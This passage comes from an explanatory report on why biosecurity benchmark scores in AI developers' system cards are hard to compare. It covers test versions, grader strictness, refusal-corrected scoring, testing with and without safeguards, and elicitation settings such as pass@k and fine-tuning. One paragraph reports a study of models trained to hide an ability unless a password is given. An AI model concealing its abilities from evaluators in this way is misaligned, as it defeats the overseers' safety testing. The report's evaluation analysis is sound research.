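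The last row is the hardest to use. SpaceXAI describes VCT as a set of problems that combine text and images, but doesn't give the number of questions, the version or the answer format. The Grok 4.6 card came out 19 days after VCT-V2, so SpaceXAI could have used either version. Grok 4.6 leads GPT-6 Astra by about 12 points, but the two formats differed by 15 points for o3 and 24 for o1, so a difference in format could explain the entire lead.

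The same card also reports Biosecurity VCT, SpaceXAI's own companion to VCT, on which Grok 4.6 scored 47.8%. Anyone who confused the two tests would place Grok 4.6 close to o3 instead of far above it. The Biosecurity VCT score is also hard to interpret, because the test mixes questions that a model should answer with questions that it should refuse, and SpaceXAI doesn't explain whether refusing the second kind counts as correct. If it does, a higher score could mean that the model knows more or that it refuses more reliably.

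Changing only the questions can change a model's rank considerably. Reflection AI ran 13 models on VCT and on two tests that SecureBio modelled on it, one about general molecular biology and one about dangerous human pathogens. All three used the multiple-response format, the same scoring rule and the same settings. Beam came first on the pathogen test, tied for third on VCT and came eighth on molecular biology. Since a model can rank so differently on three tests from one organisation, a developer's private test with a similar name is a poor substitute for the original.

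### Parts of LAB-Bench and WMDP

Developers report different parts of LAB-Bench, which can change a model's average score. In spring 2025, Google DeepMind reported ProtocolQA, SeqQA and CloningScenarios, and Anthropic reported those three plus FigQA. Grok 4 averages 50% on ProtocolQA, CloningScenarios and FigQA, but would average 60.5% without FigQA.

SpaceXAI now gives one LAB-Bench figure, 80.7% for Grok 4.6, which covers protocol, sequence and cloning questions. The figure alone doesn't show how SpaceXAI combined the categories. If a model scores 90% on a category with 300 questions and 50% on a category with 30, its combined score is 70% when the two categories count equally and 86% when every question counts equally. Readers can avoid this problem when a developer reports a score for each category.

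FutureHouse's LAB-Bench lets a model choose an option stating that it has too little information to answer, so FutureHouse uses three measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, coverage is the share that it attempts, and precision is the share of attempted questions that it answers correctly. Accuracy therefore equals precision multiplied by coverage. A model that attempts 60 questions out of 100 and gets 48 right has 60% coverage, 80% precision and 48% accuracy. A model that attempts all 100 and gets 48 right has the same accuracy but only 48% precision. A score labelled simply "LAB-Bench" could be either accuracy or precision. Refusals create a similar ambiguity in any test, because a score that leaves them out covers only the questions that the model answered.

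A combined WMDP score can rise even when scores fall in biology and chemistry, the two subjects that matter for biosecurity. Between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI's biology score fell from 90.9% to 90.0% and its chemistry score from 87.3% to 85.3%, while its computer security score rose from 83.2% to 90.1%. Weighted by the number of questions in the original test, more than half of which concern computer security, the combined score would have risen from 86.4% to 89.6%. A reader who saw only that number would think the newer model knew more about hazardous biology and chemistry. OpenAI's single WMDP score for GPT-6 Astra could hide similar changes.

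Researchers have also published filtered versions of WMDP's biology part, which leave out questions that a model can answer from the options alone, for example because the correct option is noticeably longer than the others. Scores on a filtered version are usually lower, and they can fall by different amounts for different models. If a quarter of the questions are guessable in this way, a strong model that gets all of those right and scores 90% overall would score about 87% on the rest, a drop of three points. A weaker model that gets 80% of the guessable questions right and scores 50% overall would score 40% on the rest, a drop of ten points. Readers can't tell which version a developer used if the card names only "WMDP biology", but they usually can if it gives the number of questions.

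### ProtocolQA with and without options

In OpenAI's open-ended version of ProtocolQA, each question presents a published protocol with a serious error added, describes what happened when someone followed it, and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI explained in the o3 card that it had removed the multiple-choice options to make the test harder and more realistic. Reed and colleagues cite this explanation as good practice and contrast it with OpenAI's treatment of VCT in the same card, where it named the single-select format but didn't discuss how that format might affect the result.

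In SpaceXAI's version, the model has to identify the most important mistake instead. The two versions share a name and an answer format, but finding a mistake is a different task from repairing it, since a model could identify the faulty step and then suggest a correction that doesn't work. This difference could explain part of the 38-point gap between Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

The change of format can hide a trend within one company's cards. xAI reported in April 2026 that Grok 4.20 scored 79% on the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, and SpaceXAI reported in August that Grok 4.6 scored 79.6% on the open-ended version. The only safe comparison is with Grok 4.5, which scored 87.0% on the open-ended version in the same card as Grok 4.6, so the score fell by 7.4 points between those two models.

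### Grading answers in the model's own words

When a question isn't multiple choice, developers usually use another language model, called an automatic grader or autograder, to decide whether an answer is right. The grader receives the question, the answer, and either a reference answer or a rubric, which lists the points a correct answer must contain. The developer then adds up the grader's verdicts.

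Graders differ in strictness. An answer may identify the right step but give a vague correction, or list five possible mistakes of which one is correct. A lenient grader would accept both answers and a strict one would reject both. The effect on a score follows from two error rates. Let t be the share of answers that an expert would accept, r the share of those that the grader wrongly rejects, and a the share of bad answers that it wrongly accepts. The published score is then

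score = t × (1 − r) + (1 − t) × a

If 40% of a model's answers are good, a strict grader that wrongly rejects 20% of good answers and accepts 2% of bad ones would give the model a score of 33%. A lenient grader that rejects 2% of good answers and accepts 20% of bad ones would give the same answers 51%, which is 18 points higher.

Checking the grader against a human expert doesn't remove the problem if the developer publishes only how often they agree. In this example, the strict grader agrees with the expert on 91% of answers and the lenient one on 87%. Both rates look high, but they don't show whether a grader's errors raise or lower the score. To tell, readers need to see separately how often the grader accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones, or at least the score the expert would have given on the same sample.

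In its o3 card, OpenAI describes the grading of some tests more fully than others. For a set of long questions about biological threats, it names the grader, a version of its o1-preview model without safety measures. It also says it checked the grader's verdicts against those of a trusted biosecurity expert and revised the rubric in response, but it doesn't give the rate of agreement. OpenAI doesn't name a grader for the open-ended ProtocolQA, and SpaceXAI doesn't name one for its version, so a comparison between the two fails the fifth check as well as the first.

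Reflection AI used three models, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, to grade answers to World-Class Biology, a SecureBio test with 96 questions that models answer in their own words. Each model graded every answer against a rubric written by experts, and an answer counted as correct if at least two accepted it. Reflection AI also tested the three models on the same questions, so each graded its own answers, which might have raised its score if models tend to favour reasoning like their own. The majority vote limits this effect because one grader can't pass an answer alone. Anyone can download the three models, so outsiders can use the same graders for other models, which they couldn't do with a private grader.

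SecureBio's scores for GPT-5.5 on the same test show how hard it can be to explain a change afterwards. In April 2026, SecureBio gave the pre-release model 53.2%. Its later summary for GPT-5.6 Sol lists Sol at 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5. The pre-release model refused 4.9% of the questions, but leaving those out would raise its score only to about 56%, so refusals can't account for the whole difference. SecureBio may have tested a different version of GPT-5.5, or it may have changed the settings or the grader. It doesn't give the reason in its summary.

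A card with an open-ended score should therefore name the grading model and its version, describe what the grader saw, and report how its grades compared with those of human experts. McCaslin and colleagues include all of this in their proposed reporting standard. The developer should also regrade its older models whenever it changes the grader. Otherwise a new model may score higher because the grader changed, even if the questions are the same.

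## How refusals and safeguards change a score

Two developers can use the same questions, scoring rule and grader and still publish scores that aren't comparable, because their models refuse different shares of the questions. Readers need to know how many questions each model refused and how the developer treated those refusals.

### Refusals by the model and blocks by a filter

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests. These refusals come from the model's weights, so they appear wherever the model runs. Many developers also add a content filter, a separate program that checks requests and answers and blocks the ones it classifies as hazardous. The developer can switch the filter off for a test without changing the model.

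OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes both safety training and classifier filters that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it. OpenAI ran its disallowed-content tests without the filters to check the model's own behaviour. SecureBio also records two kinds of refusal separately. A "content filter" refusal is when the developer's system blocks a request, and a "model refusal" is when the model declines, or answers only in part and cites safety concerns.

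One model can refuse everything or almost nothing, depending on which layers are active. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives refusal rates for several variants of the same checkpoint on one hazardous task about the screening of DNA orders:

| Variant of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| No safeguards of either kind | 0% |
| Filters off, early variant | 2.1% |
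| Filters off, updated variant | 100% |
| Filters on, as in the public product | 100% |

Earlier OpenAI models had refused this task even with the filters off, so SecureBio reported the 2.1% to OpenAI, which sent the updated variant. A test that counted refusals as wrong would give zero to the last two variants but not the first two, although all four have the same underlying abilities.

### Raw and refusal-corrected scores

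The raw score counts every refusal as a wrong answer, and the refusal-corrected score leaves the refused questions out. They work like accuracy and precision in LAB-Bench, with refusals in place of the questions a model chose to skip. If r is the share of questions the model refused and a is its accuracy on the questions it answered, then

raw score = (1 − r) × a

refusal-corrected score = a

Suppose a model refuses 35 questions out of 100 and gets 52 of the other 65 right. Here r is 0.35 and a is 0.80, so the raw score is 52% and the corrected score is 80%. Neither number is necessarily what the model would have scored if it had answered everything. It might have got all 35 refused questions wrong, for a total of 52%, or all of them right, for a total of 87%. In general:

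(1 − r)a ≤ score without refusals ≤ (1 − r)a + r

The width of this range is r, the share of the test the model refuses. If a model refuses 5% of a test, its score without refusals is uncertain by five points, and if it refuses 35%, the score is uncertain by 35 points. Even ignoring chance, a reader can be sure which of two models knows more only if their ranges don't overlap.

OpenAI publishes the top of the range for some tests, to allow for ability that safety training may hide. This makes sense for a safety threshold, where overlooking a danger is the worse mistake. But it is a poor way to rank models, because each refusal raises the score, and a model that refused every question would get 100%.

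Small differences between two organisations' scores can also come from how each one counts refusals. SecureBio put GPT-6.2 Astra at about 61% on VCT, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra, which implies about 58% for the older model. OpenAI reported 55.78% for GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio states that its scores are refusal-corrected. If OpenAI counted refusals as wrong, a refusal share of about 4% would explain the gap, though the two organisations may also have run the model with different settings.

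### A ranking that changes with the rule

In April 2026, SecureBio tested the pre-release GPT-5.5 checkpoint on World-Class Biology with OpenAI's filters off, and it scored 53.2%. SecureBio compared the checkpoint with three earlier OpenAI models that each refused about 16% of the questions, and published corrected scores for those three. Scores marked "about" in the table are calculated from SecureBio's figures.

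| Model | Refused | Raw score | Refusal-corrected score | Refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | About 16% | About 53% | 63.2% | About 69% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | 4.9% | 53.2% | About 56% | About 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | About 16% | About 48% | 57.2% | About 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | About 16% | About 47% | 56.2% | About 63% |

The GPT-5.5 checkpoint ties with GPT-5.2 Pro for first place on raw scores but comes last of the four on corrected scores. There it is about seven points behind GPT-5.2 Pro and only slightly behind GPT-5.2.

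SecureBio doesn't say whether 53.2% is a raw or a corrected score. The table treats it as raw because SecureBio, in the same sentence, ranks the checkpoint "second highest" of all the frontier models it had tested. Three models beat the checkpoint on corrected scores, so it could only have come second on raw ones. SecureBio could have ranked the models by raw score and then printed a corrected score for this one, which would put the checkpoint's raw score at about 51%. That seems unlikely, and the checkpoint would still be second on raw scores and fourth on corrected ones.

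The ten-point gap between the checkpoint's 53.2% and GPT-5.2 Pro's 63.2% comes from comparing a raw score with a corrected one. Comparing two raw scores or two corrected scores gives a gap of either about zero or about seven points. The refusal shares may not be comparable either. SecureBio notes that on another of its tests, GPT-5.4's refusals included blocks by OpenAI's filters, which were off for the new checkpoint. If the same was true here, some of the 16% came from the filters and not from the model.

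### When a model refuses most of the test

In the same assessment, the GPT-5.5 checkpoint scored 64.7% on SecureBio's test about dangerous human pathogens and refused almost nothing. The only models with higher corrected scores were GPT-5.4, which refused 35% of the test, and Claude Opus 4, which refused more than 90%.

Claude Opus 4 was about a year old by then, so it would be surprising if it knew more about these pathogens than OpenAI's newest model. Its corrected score is based on fewer than one in ten questions. If it refused exactly 90% and got 70% of the rest right, its score without refusals could be anywhere from 7% to 97%. SecureBio puts a warning sign next to any model that refuses more than 90% of a test, and fades the data point for any model that refuses more than 25%. On its molecular biology test, where Claude Opus 4 refused over half the questions, SecureBio says only that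 the checkpoint beat every model that answered more than half.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a SecureBio test in which models use software tools to complete three biology tasks. It excludes refused attempts from the scores and marks results where a model refused at least half of the attempts, at least 90%, or all of them. On the DNA fragment design task, Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on the attempts it answered but refused more than half, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 96% and refused none. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first with refusals excluded, but it would score below 50% if refusals counted as failures.

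Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at the hazardous task about DNA screening, so they have no corrected score. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has the highest remaining score, 78%. It may be the most capable model on this task, but the comparison excludes three of its strongest competitors.

Repeated attempts add another choice in scoring. A developer usually asks each question several times, and a model may refuse on some attempts and answer on others. For example, a test might have two questions with ten attempts at each. The model answers the first question every time and is right five times. It refuses the second question nine times and answers correctly on the remaining attempt.

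- The raw score is 6 correct attempts out of 20, or 30%.
- If the developer pools all the answered attempts, the corrected score is 6 out of 11, or 55%.
- If it works out each question's accuracy first and then averages them, the corrected score is 75%, because the second question counts as 100%.

Both of the last two figures are refusal-corrected, so a developer should say which method it used.

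### Why the refused questions matter

A score corrected for refusals is a fair estimate of what a model knows only if the refused questions are about as hard as the others. They may not be, because developers train models and filters to react to hazardous topics, and questions on those topics can differ from the rest in other ways, including difficulty.

Suppose two models have identical knowledge, and each would get 80% of a test's 65 ordinary questions and 40% of its 35 hazardous ones right. The first model answers everything and scores 66%. The second refuses all the hazardous questions and scores 80% after refused questions are excluded, so it appears to know much more. If the hazardous questions were easier than the others, the second model would appear to know less.

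OpenAI's newest model for biologists, GPT-Rosalind-6, offers a rare chance to see this effect in real results. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) came out on October 30. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the model has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI changed only the limits on what it will answer and who may use it.

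On a biological risk test that OpenAI built with Gryphon Scientific, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the time and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. With refusals counted as wrong, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3% and GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3%. The card addendum lists the test as "Biorisk knowledge", but the percentages fit a set of 60 questions, so it is probably the Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting test under another name. On that assumption, the published scores give these counts:

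| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38 | 47 |
| Refused | 16 | 4 |
| Wrong | 6 | 9 |
| Raw score | 63.3% | 78.3% |
| Refusal-corrected score | 86% | 84% |
| Refusals counted as correct | 90% | 85.0% |

The refusals come to 27% and 7% of the questions, slightly below OpenAI's rates, probably because OpenAI measured refusals over all attempts but took each model's most frequent answer from 32 attempts as its final one.

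The same weights produced raw scores 15 points apart but corrected scores only about two points apart, so correcting for refusals removed most of a difference that had nothing to do with knowledge. GPT-Rosalind-6 answered 12 questions that GPT-6 Astra had refused, and it had nine more correct answers in total. If the results on the other questions stayed the same, it got 75% of those 12 right, while GPT-6 Astra got 86% of the questions it answered. The refused questions seem to have been somewhat harder, which made GPT-6 Astra's corrected score a little too high.

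Counting refusals as correct gave GPT-6 Astra an even higher score, 90%, but the same weights scored at most 85% when the model answered more of the test. The five-point gap is only three questions, so chance could explain part of it.

Whether GPT-Rosalind-6 passes OpenAI's 80% threshold for this test also depends on the choice of rule. Its raw score is 78.3%, but OpenAI uses the higher figure of 85.0%, which gives the model three passes out of four on OpenAI's tests for High capability.

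A developer could avoid some of these problems by comparing two models only on the questions that both answered. This would make the comparison fair for those questions, but it would leave out most of the hazardous material that the test is meant to cover.

### Refusals that still earn marks

A refused question can still earn credit, although the formula for the raw score assumes it earns nothing. In SecureBio's April 2026 tests, some answers contained both a refusal statement and material that met part of the scoring criteria. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint partly or completely refused 23% of the attempts at the DNA screening task, but it still usually submitted something partly correct. On one protein design task, every attempt included a refusal, and the raw score was still above zero.

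If b is the average credit that refused answers earn, the formula becomes

raw score = (1 − r) × a + r × b

With r at 0.35 and a at 0.80 as before, if refused answers earned 20% on average, the raw score would rise from 52% to 59%. The corrected score would stay at 80% under the rule SecureBio used on the protein tasks, which excluded every attempt with a refusal statement, whatever else the model wrote. Another evaluator might count the same answers as partial successes and keep them, so a developer should define what it counts as a refusal.

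A 90% refusal rate on hazardous requests overstates the protection a model gives if some of the refusals include useful help.

### Refusal rates after release

A model's refusal rate can change after its card comes out. SecureBio has a separate test for this, BioTIER, which uses 542 biology prompts, including hazardous ones that a model should refuse and harmless ones that it should answer. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Most of the models tracked in October and early November were steady, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%.

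A similar change would affect a raw knowledge score. If the model in the earlier example refused 15% of questions instead of 35%, and still scored 80% on the ones it answered, its raw score would rise from 52% to 68% with no gain in knowledge.

Refusals can also depend on the user. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can apply a stricter limit to users flagged as possibly high-risk. The public model therefore has no single refusal rate, and a raw score reflects how it responds to one kind of user on one date.

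### Testing before and after safeguards

Developers can avoid most refusals by testing a helpful-only model, which they have trained or adjusted to refuse little or nothing. SecureBio calls a model "railfree" if its filters are off and it has no learned refusals. Testing railfree models lets SecureBio compare them on tasks that the public versions won't attempt. On a harder version of the DNA screening task, for example, the railfree GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% and the railfree GPT-6 Astra 72.8%.

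A score from a helpful-only model estimates what someone could do if the safeguards failed or they stole the weights. A score from the public model is closer to what an ordinary user can get. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should publish both. They use "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" for a model before and after safeguards.

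Their argument is that different combinations of results call for different actions:

| | Refuses dangerous requests | Often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Lacks dangerous capabilities** | Probably safe to release, even with public weights | May be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next model |
| **Has dangerous capabilities** | May be safe behind an API (an interface that keeps the weights private), if the developer protects the weights | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

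A developer that tests only the public model can't tell whether a low score comes from missing knowledge or from refusals, and testing only the helpful-only model and finding nothing dangerous doesn't show whether the safeguards work. McCaslin and colleagues raise the same concern and, in their standard, ask developers to state which safeguards were active during each test.

One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument that its model is safe. If the helpful-only model can't do anything dangerous, the strength of the safeguards doesn't matter yet. Bowen and colleagues reply that tests should also help developers prepare for later models, which may be dangerous. This is a reasonable argument for running the second test, but a weaker one for delaying a release until that test is finished.

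Another objection is that a helpful-only model is itself a risk, because someone could steal it. Bowen and colleagues think tight security and restricted access can deal with this. The risk probably grows with the model's abilities, so the models for which helpful-only testing is most useful are also the most dangerous to keep in that form.

### Four models tested both ways

Bowen and colleagues tried their approach on four models. They had no helpful-only versions, so they measured knowledge with the roughly 400 chemistry questions in WMDP, which the public models almost never refuse. They then used GPT-4o to rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied.

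| Model | Accuracy on WMDP chemistry | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

o1 and GPT-4o have about the same knowledge, but GPT-4o gave help several times as often. With 60% accuracy as the limit for acceptable knowledge, both models exceed it, and only o1 has refusals strong enough to justify a release behind an API. With the limit at 80%, all four models are acceptable, and GPT-4o's high compliance becomes a warning about future models.

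In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a shorter account of the work, Bowen and colleagues call their limits of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance arbitrary. The results are still a useful illustration, but 39 requests are too few to rank the models' safeguards, since the difference between 10% and 15% is only two requests. The models were all from 2024, and their makers have since replaced them.

### What developers disclose

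Bowen and colleagues also reviewed what developers had published about dangerous capabilities up to early 2025.

| Developer and model | Version tested | What the developer disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Before and after safeguards | Scores for both |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | A "low-refusal" version | Whether the model crossed set thresholds, but no refusal rate |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | After safeguards | That refusals had become more frequent, but no rate |
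| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear | One sentence on chemical, biological and similar risks |
| Alibaba, Qwen-2 | After safeguards | A brief test on crime, fraud, pornography and privacy |
| DeepSeek, V3 | None | No safety tests |

The label "low-refusal" is hard to interpret because Anthropic didn't say how often the model refused. Meta had a similar problem in its computer security tests, where a version it described as having no guardrails still refused some requests. Scores from two "helpful-only" models are therefore comparable only if both developers publish refusal rates.

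*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a review dated July 2025, found that outside evaluators mostly tested the public versions of models. SecureBio's work on railfree models shows that at least one evaluator has since had more access. The review is also out of date on OpenAI's card for o3, which it describes as still to come, although OpenAI had published it in April 2025.

Developers vary in how they handle refusals in 2026. For GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI tested a version that still refuses some questions, and published one score that counts refusals as wrong and another that counts them as correct. Readers can work out the corrected score from these, so the two scores are nearly as useful as a helpful-only result, though less so when the model refuses a large share of the questions.

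SpaceXAI reports refusal rates separately from its knowledge scores. It also separated them when it publicised results from LatchBio, an outside company whose headline score combines refusals of harmful tasks with completion of routine ones. SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the harmful tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, for a combined score of about 62%. A model with the two figures swapped would get the same combined score but be safer and less useful.

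Anthropic's 2025 uplift trial used a version of Claude without safeguards, so the company was still measuring some capabilities that way after the review. Google DeepMind and Meta have published newer cards than the ones in the table, so their rows may not describe their current practices.

OpenAI's newest card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), appeared on November 17. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that results on the tests for High biological capability fell slightly, and that OpenAI had adjusted the models' refusal limits after they became easier to manipulate. Stricter refusals would lower a raw score even if the model knew as much as before. But refusals probably don't explain every decline, because SecureBio's corrected scores for GPT-6.2 Astra also fell on molecular biology and World-Class Biology, though they rose on VCT and the pathogen test.

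### When the helpful-only model scores lower

A helpful-only model can score lower than the public version, even though it answers the same questions and some extra ones. Developers often train a model to be skilled and to refuse at the same time, so there may be no version from before the safeguards. They then have to make one with additional training, which can damage other abilities. They may also start from an earlier checkpoint that missed some of the final training.

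Comparing the public model with the helpful-only version can show whether the helpful-only version has lost abilities. Suppose the public model refuses 10 questions out of 100 and gets 72 right. Its raw score is 72%, and its corrected score, which leaves out refusals, is 80%. A helpful-only version that kept all its abilities should get about 72 of the 90 answered questions right, plus some of the 10 refused ones.

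- A score of 75% would be plausible, because the refused questions may have been hard.
- A score of 69% would mean that the helpful-only version had lost some ability or been unlucky.

Tuning a model to refuse less can cause only a small loss of accuracy. Bowen and colleagues found that Llama 3 models tuned to be helpful-only kept their accuracy on WMDP chemistry while refusing much less. That is only one multiple-choice test, and similar tuning could reduce performance more on long answers or tasks that use software tools. SecureBio's corrected VCT scores for four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra were all between about 59% and 62%, so the choice of safeguards made little difference on that test.

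Developers should publish the helpful-only score next to the public model's raw score and refusal rate. If the raw score is higher, it is the better basis for a safety decision, because the public model has already achieved it.

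## How the model was run and which version was tested

A developer that gives its model web search, plenty of time to reason and five attempts at each question will usually report a higher score than one that asks each question once. Elicitation means everything a tester does to draw out a model's best performance, and developers differ in how much of it they do. They also differ in which version of a model they test, since they may run tests before training ends and keep changing the model after release.

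### Settings that move a score

1. **Prompt.** This covers the standing instructions and the wording of the question. Asking a model to break a problem into parts often improves its answer, and unclear instructions about the answer format can cost it marks.
2. **Worked examples.** Sample questions with answers, placed before the real question, show the model what a good answer looks like.
3. **Reasoning effort.** Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the user chooses how much. More reasoning gives the model more chances to notice a mistake.
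4. **Tools and web search.** A model that can run code can calculate instead of estimating. One with web search can look up facts it doesn't know, and on a public test it may even find the answers.
5. **Agent software.** A program called a harness or scaffold runs the model in a loop, hands it files and tool results, and decides when to stop.
6. **Sampling.** Models choose words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time. More randomness makes repeated attempts more varied, which helps if the tester keeps the best one.
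7. **Number of attempts.** The tester may keep the first answer, the best one or the most common one, or average them all.
8. **Fine-tuning for the test.** The developer can train the model further on similar questions. This can bring out knowledge that ordinary prompts miss, but it spoils the test if the training material includes the test's own questions.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, treats elicitation as an experiment in its own right. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the checklist its researchers follow. They establish a baseline, run a small pilot study, find and fix gross failures, check for leaked test data, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They also record the techniques that failed, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

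AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training the model with five to twenty times more computing power. But AISI does not report biology scores with and without the techniques, so the estimate is hard to convert into points on a test like VCT.

AISI also uses elicitation to model different attackers. A well-funded group could build elaborate software around a model, while a novice would probably just type in questions. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a similar approach in OpenAI's pilot exercise for GPT-6.2 Astra, in which two experts in pandemic science used deliberately minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate an adversary without specialist knowledge. They concluded that the model was weak at devising new threats. This is useful evidence about unskilled users, but a specialist with better prompts might get more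 out of the same model.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a question on each attempt. The chance that it fails five times in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If the tester counts the question as solved when any of the five attempts succeeds, the model's chance rises to 83%. Evaluators call this measure pass at five, or pass@5. For k independent attempts, each with a chance p of success,

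pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The same model could score 30% on a card that reports single attempts and 83% on one that reports pass@5, so the two scores can't be compared.

Readers can't reliably convert one figure into the other either, because the result depends on how the model's chances vary between questions. Each of the three models in this table averages 30% on a single attempt:

| Chance of success on each attempt | Single attempt | Pass@5 |
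|---|---|---|
| 30% on every question | 30% | 83% |
| 50% on half the questions, 10% on the other half | 30% | 69% |
| 100% on three questions in ten, 0% on the rest | 30% | 30% |

Repeated attempts help the first model most, because it has some chance of getting each question right. They don't help the third at all, because it gets each question right either every time or never. A published pass@5 score doesn't determine the single-attempt score either, since a pass@5 of 69% is compatible with anything from 21% to 69%.

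Another method is voting, in which the model answers each question many times and the tester keeps the most common answer. Voting makes the model's most likely answer even more likely to be the final one, so unlike pass@k, it can lower a score. With 31 attempts at a two-option question, a model that is right on 60% of attempts will get the vote right about 87% of the time, but one that is right on 40% of attempts will get it right only about 13% of the time.

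The Future of Life Institute compared seven developers in July 2025 and found that Anthropic reported pass@5 (at least one success in five attempts) for its long-form virology tasks, while OpenAI reported a vote over 32 attempts for its multiple-choice biorisk questions. For computer security, Anthropic reported pass@30 and OpenAI pass@12. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would score 79% under pass@30 and 46% under pass@12.

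The most informative scoring rule depends on whether the user can recognise a correct answer. A programmer can run five versions of a piece of code and keep the one that works. A novice with five suggestions for fixing a failed experiment may need days in a laboratory to find the right one, so a single-attempt score probably better reflects the help they would get. An expert could discard the bad suggestions quickly, so pass@5 is a reasonable choice for a developer that wants to be cautious.

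### Measured effects on biology scores

A correction to OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra provides one of the clearest measurements of a single setting's effect. The card included SecureBio's result on World-Class Biology, the test with 96 open-ended questions, from a run in which the model had web search but the models it was compared with did not. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI corrected the score from 61.6% to 59.2%, as Infobae reported. Web search therefore raised the score by 2.4 points, or two to three questions. GPT-6.2 Astra leads GPT-6 Astra by only about three points on VCT, so an effect of this size could account for most of a gap between two successive models.

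Reasoning effort can matter more, although the evidence comes from other subjects. SpaceXAI ran Grok 4.6 at two levels, "high" and "xhigh", on several coding and engineering tests. The higher level raised the score on a circuit-design test from 53.0% to 60.0%, but added only about one point or less on three others. SpaceXAI reports biology results only at "high". If the extra effort helped by a similar amount on VCT, Grok 4.6's score would rise from 67.4% to between 68% and 74%.

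This also affects the comparison with Grok 4.5, which scored 65.5% on VCT in the same card. Both models ran at "high", which was the highest level Grok 4.5 offered, but Grok 4.6 has a level above it. The two-point rise may therefore understate the improvement.

When a model uses software tools to carry out a task, its score depends partly on the harness. LatchBio ran 22 pairings of a model and a harness on 111 biosecurity tasks, about half of them on viruses. Excluding refusals, pass rates ranged from 25.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in a harness called PI to 50.3% for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's own Claude Code. These two pairings differ in both model and harness, so the 25-point gap doesn't show how much either contributed. Results from the same harness allow a better comparison between models.

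Software can also limit a model's performance. In a biology exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic asked teams of specialists to work on difficult problems with the model's help. The teams had significant practical trouble. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic as attributing this partly to specific products and tools and not necessarily to the model. With smoother software, the teams might have produced better work using the same model.

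Fine-tuning may be the most powerful of the eight settings. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 paper, describes models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. When researchers tried to recover the ability without the password, fine-tuning worked best. Giving the model worked examples or writing the start of its answer worked fairly well, but steering its internal activity did not.

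These models were designed to hide their abilities, so ordinary models may respond differently. The result still suggests that developers could be leaving out the strongest technique. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, none of the seven developers reported fine-tuning a model for a particular kind of test, although OpenAI and Anthropic had both tested helpful-only versions. Leaving out fine-tuning matters most for models with public weights, because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it.

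### What recent cards disclose

In its Grok 4.6 model card, SpaceXAI gives the reasoning effort beside every biology score and states that the tests ran without production safeguards unless otherwise noted. For BixBench, the computational biology test, the model had its usual tools in Grok Build, SpaceXAI's own harness, so its 93.8% is not comparable with a score from a model that had no tools. SpaceXAI doesn't give the prompts or the number of attempts for any of the biology tests.

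OpenAI discloses the number of attempts on its biorisk questions. Infobae reports that for GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI also ran three tests of useful life-science work with the largest reasoning budget it tried. One of them, a genomics test, used a different setup from the public product, so customers may not see the same results.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card also includes a simulated laboratory project that would take several weeks in real life. Turner quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model received no further guidance once a run had started. The test therefore measures how well the model works alone, and a scientist who corrected it along the way could probably get better results.

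One card can also combine several versions and settings. In its September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports testing a helpful-only variant on covert influence campaigns and running other tests in Claude Code without the additional safeguards it applies in production. A general statement at the front of a card may not apply to every test, so readers should check the settings for each one.

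### How the tested model can differ from the released one

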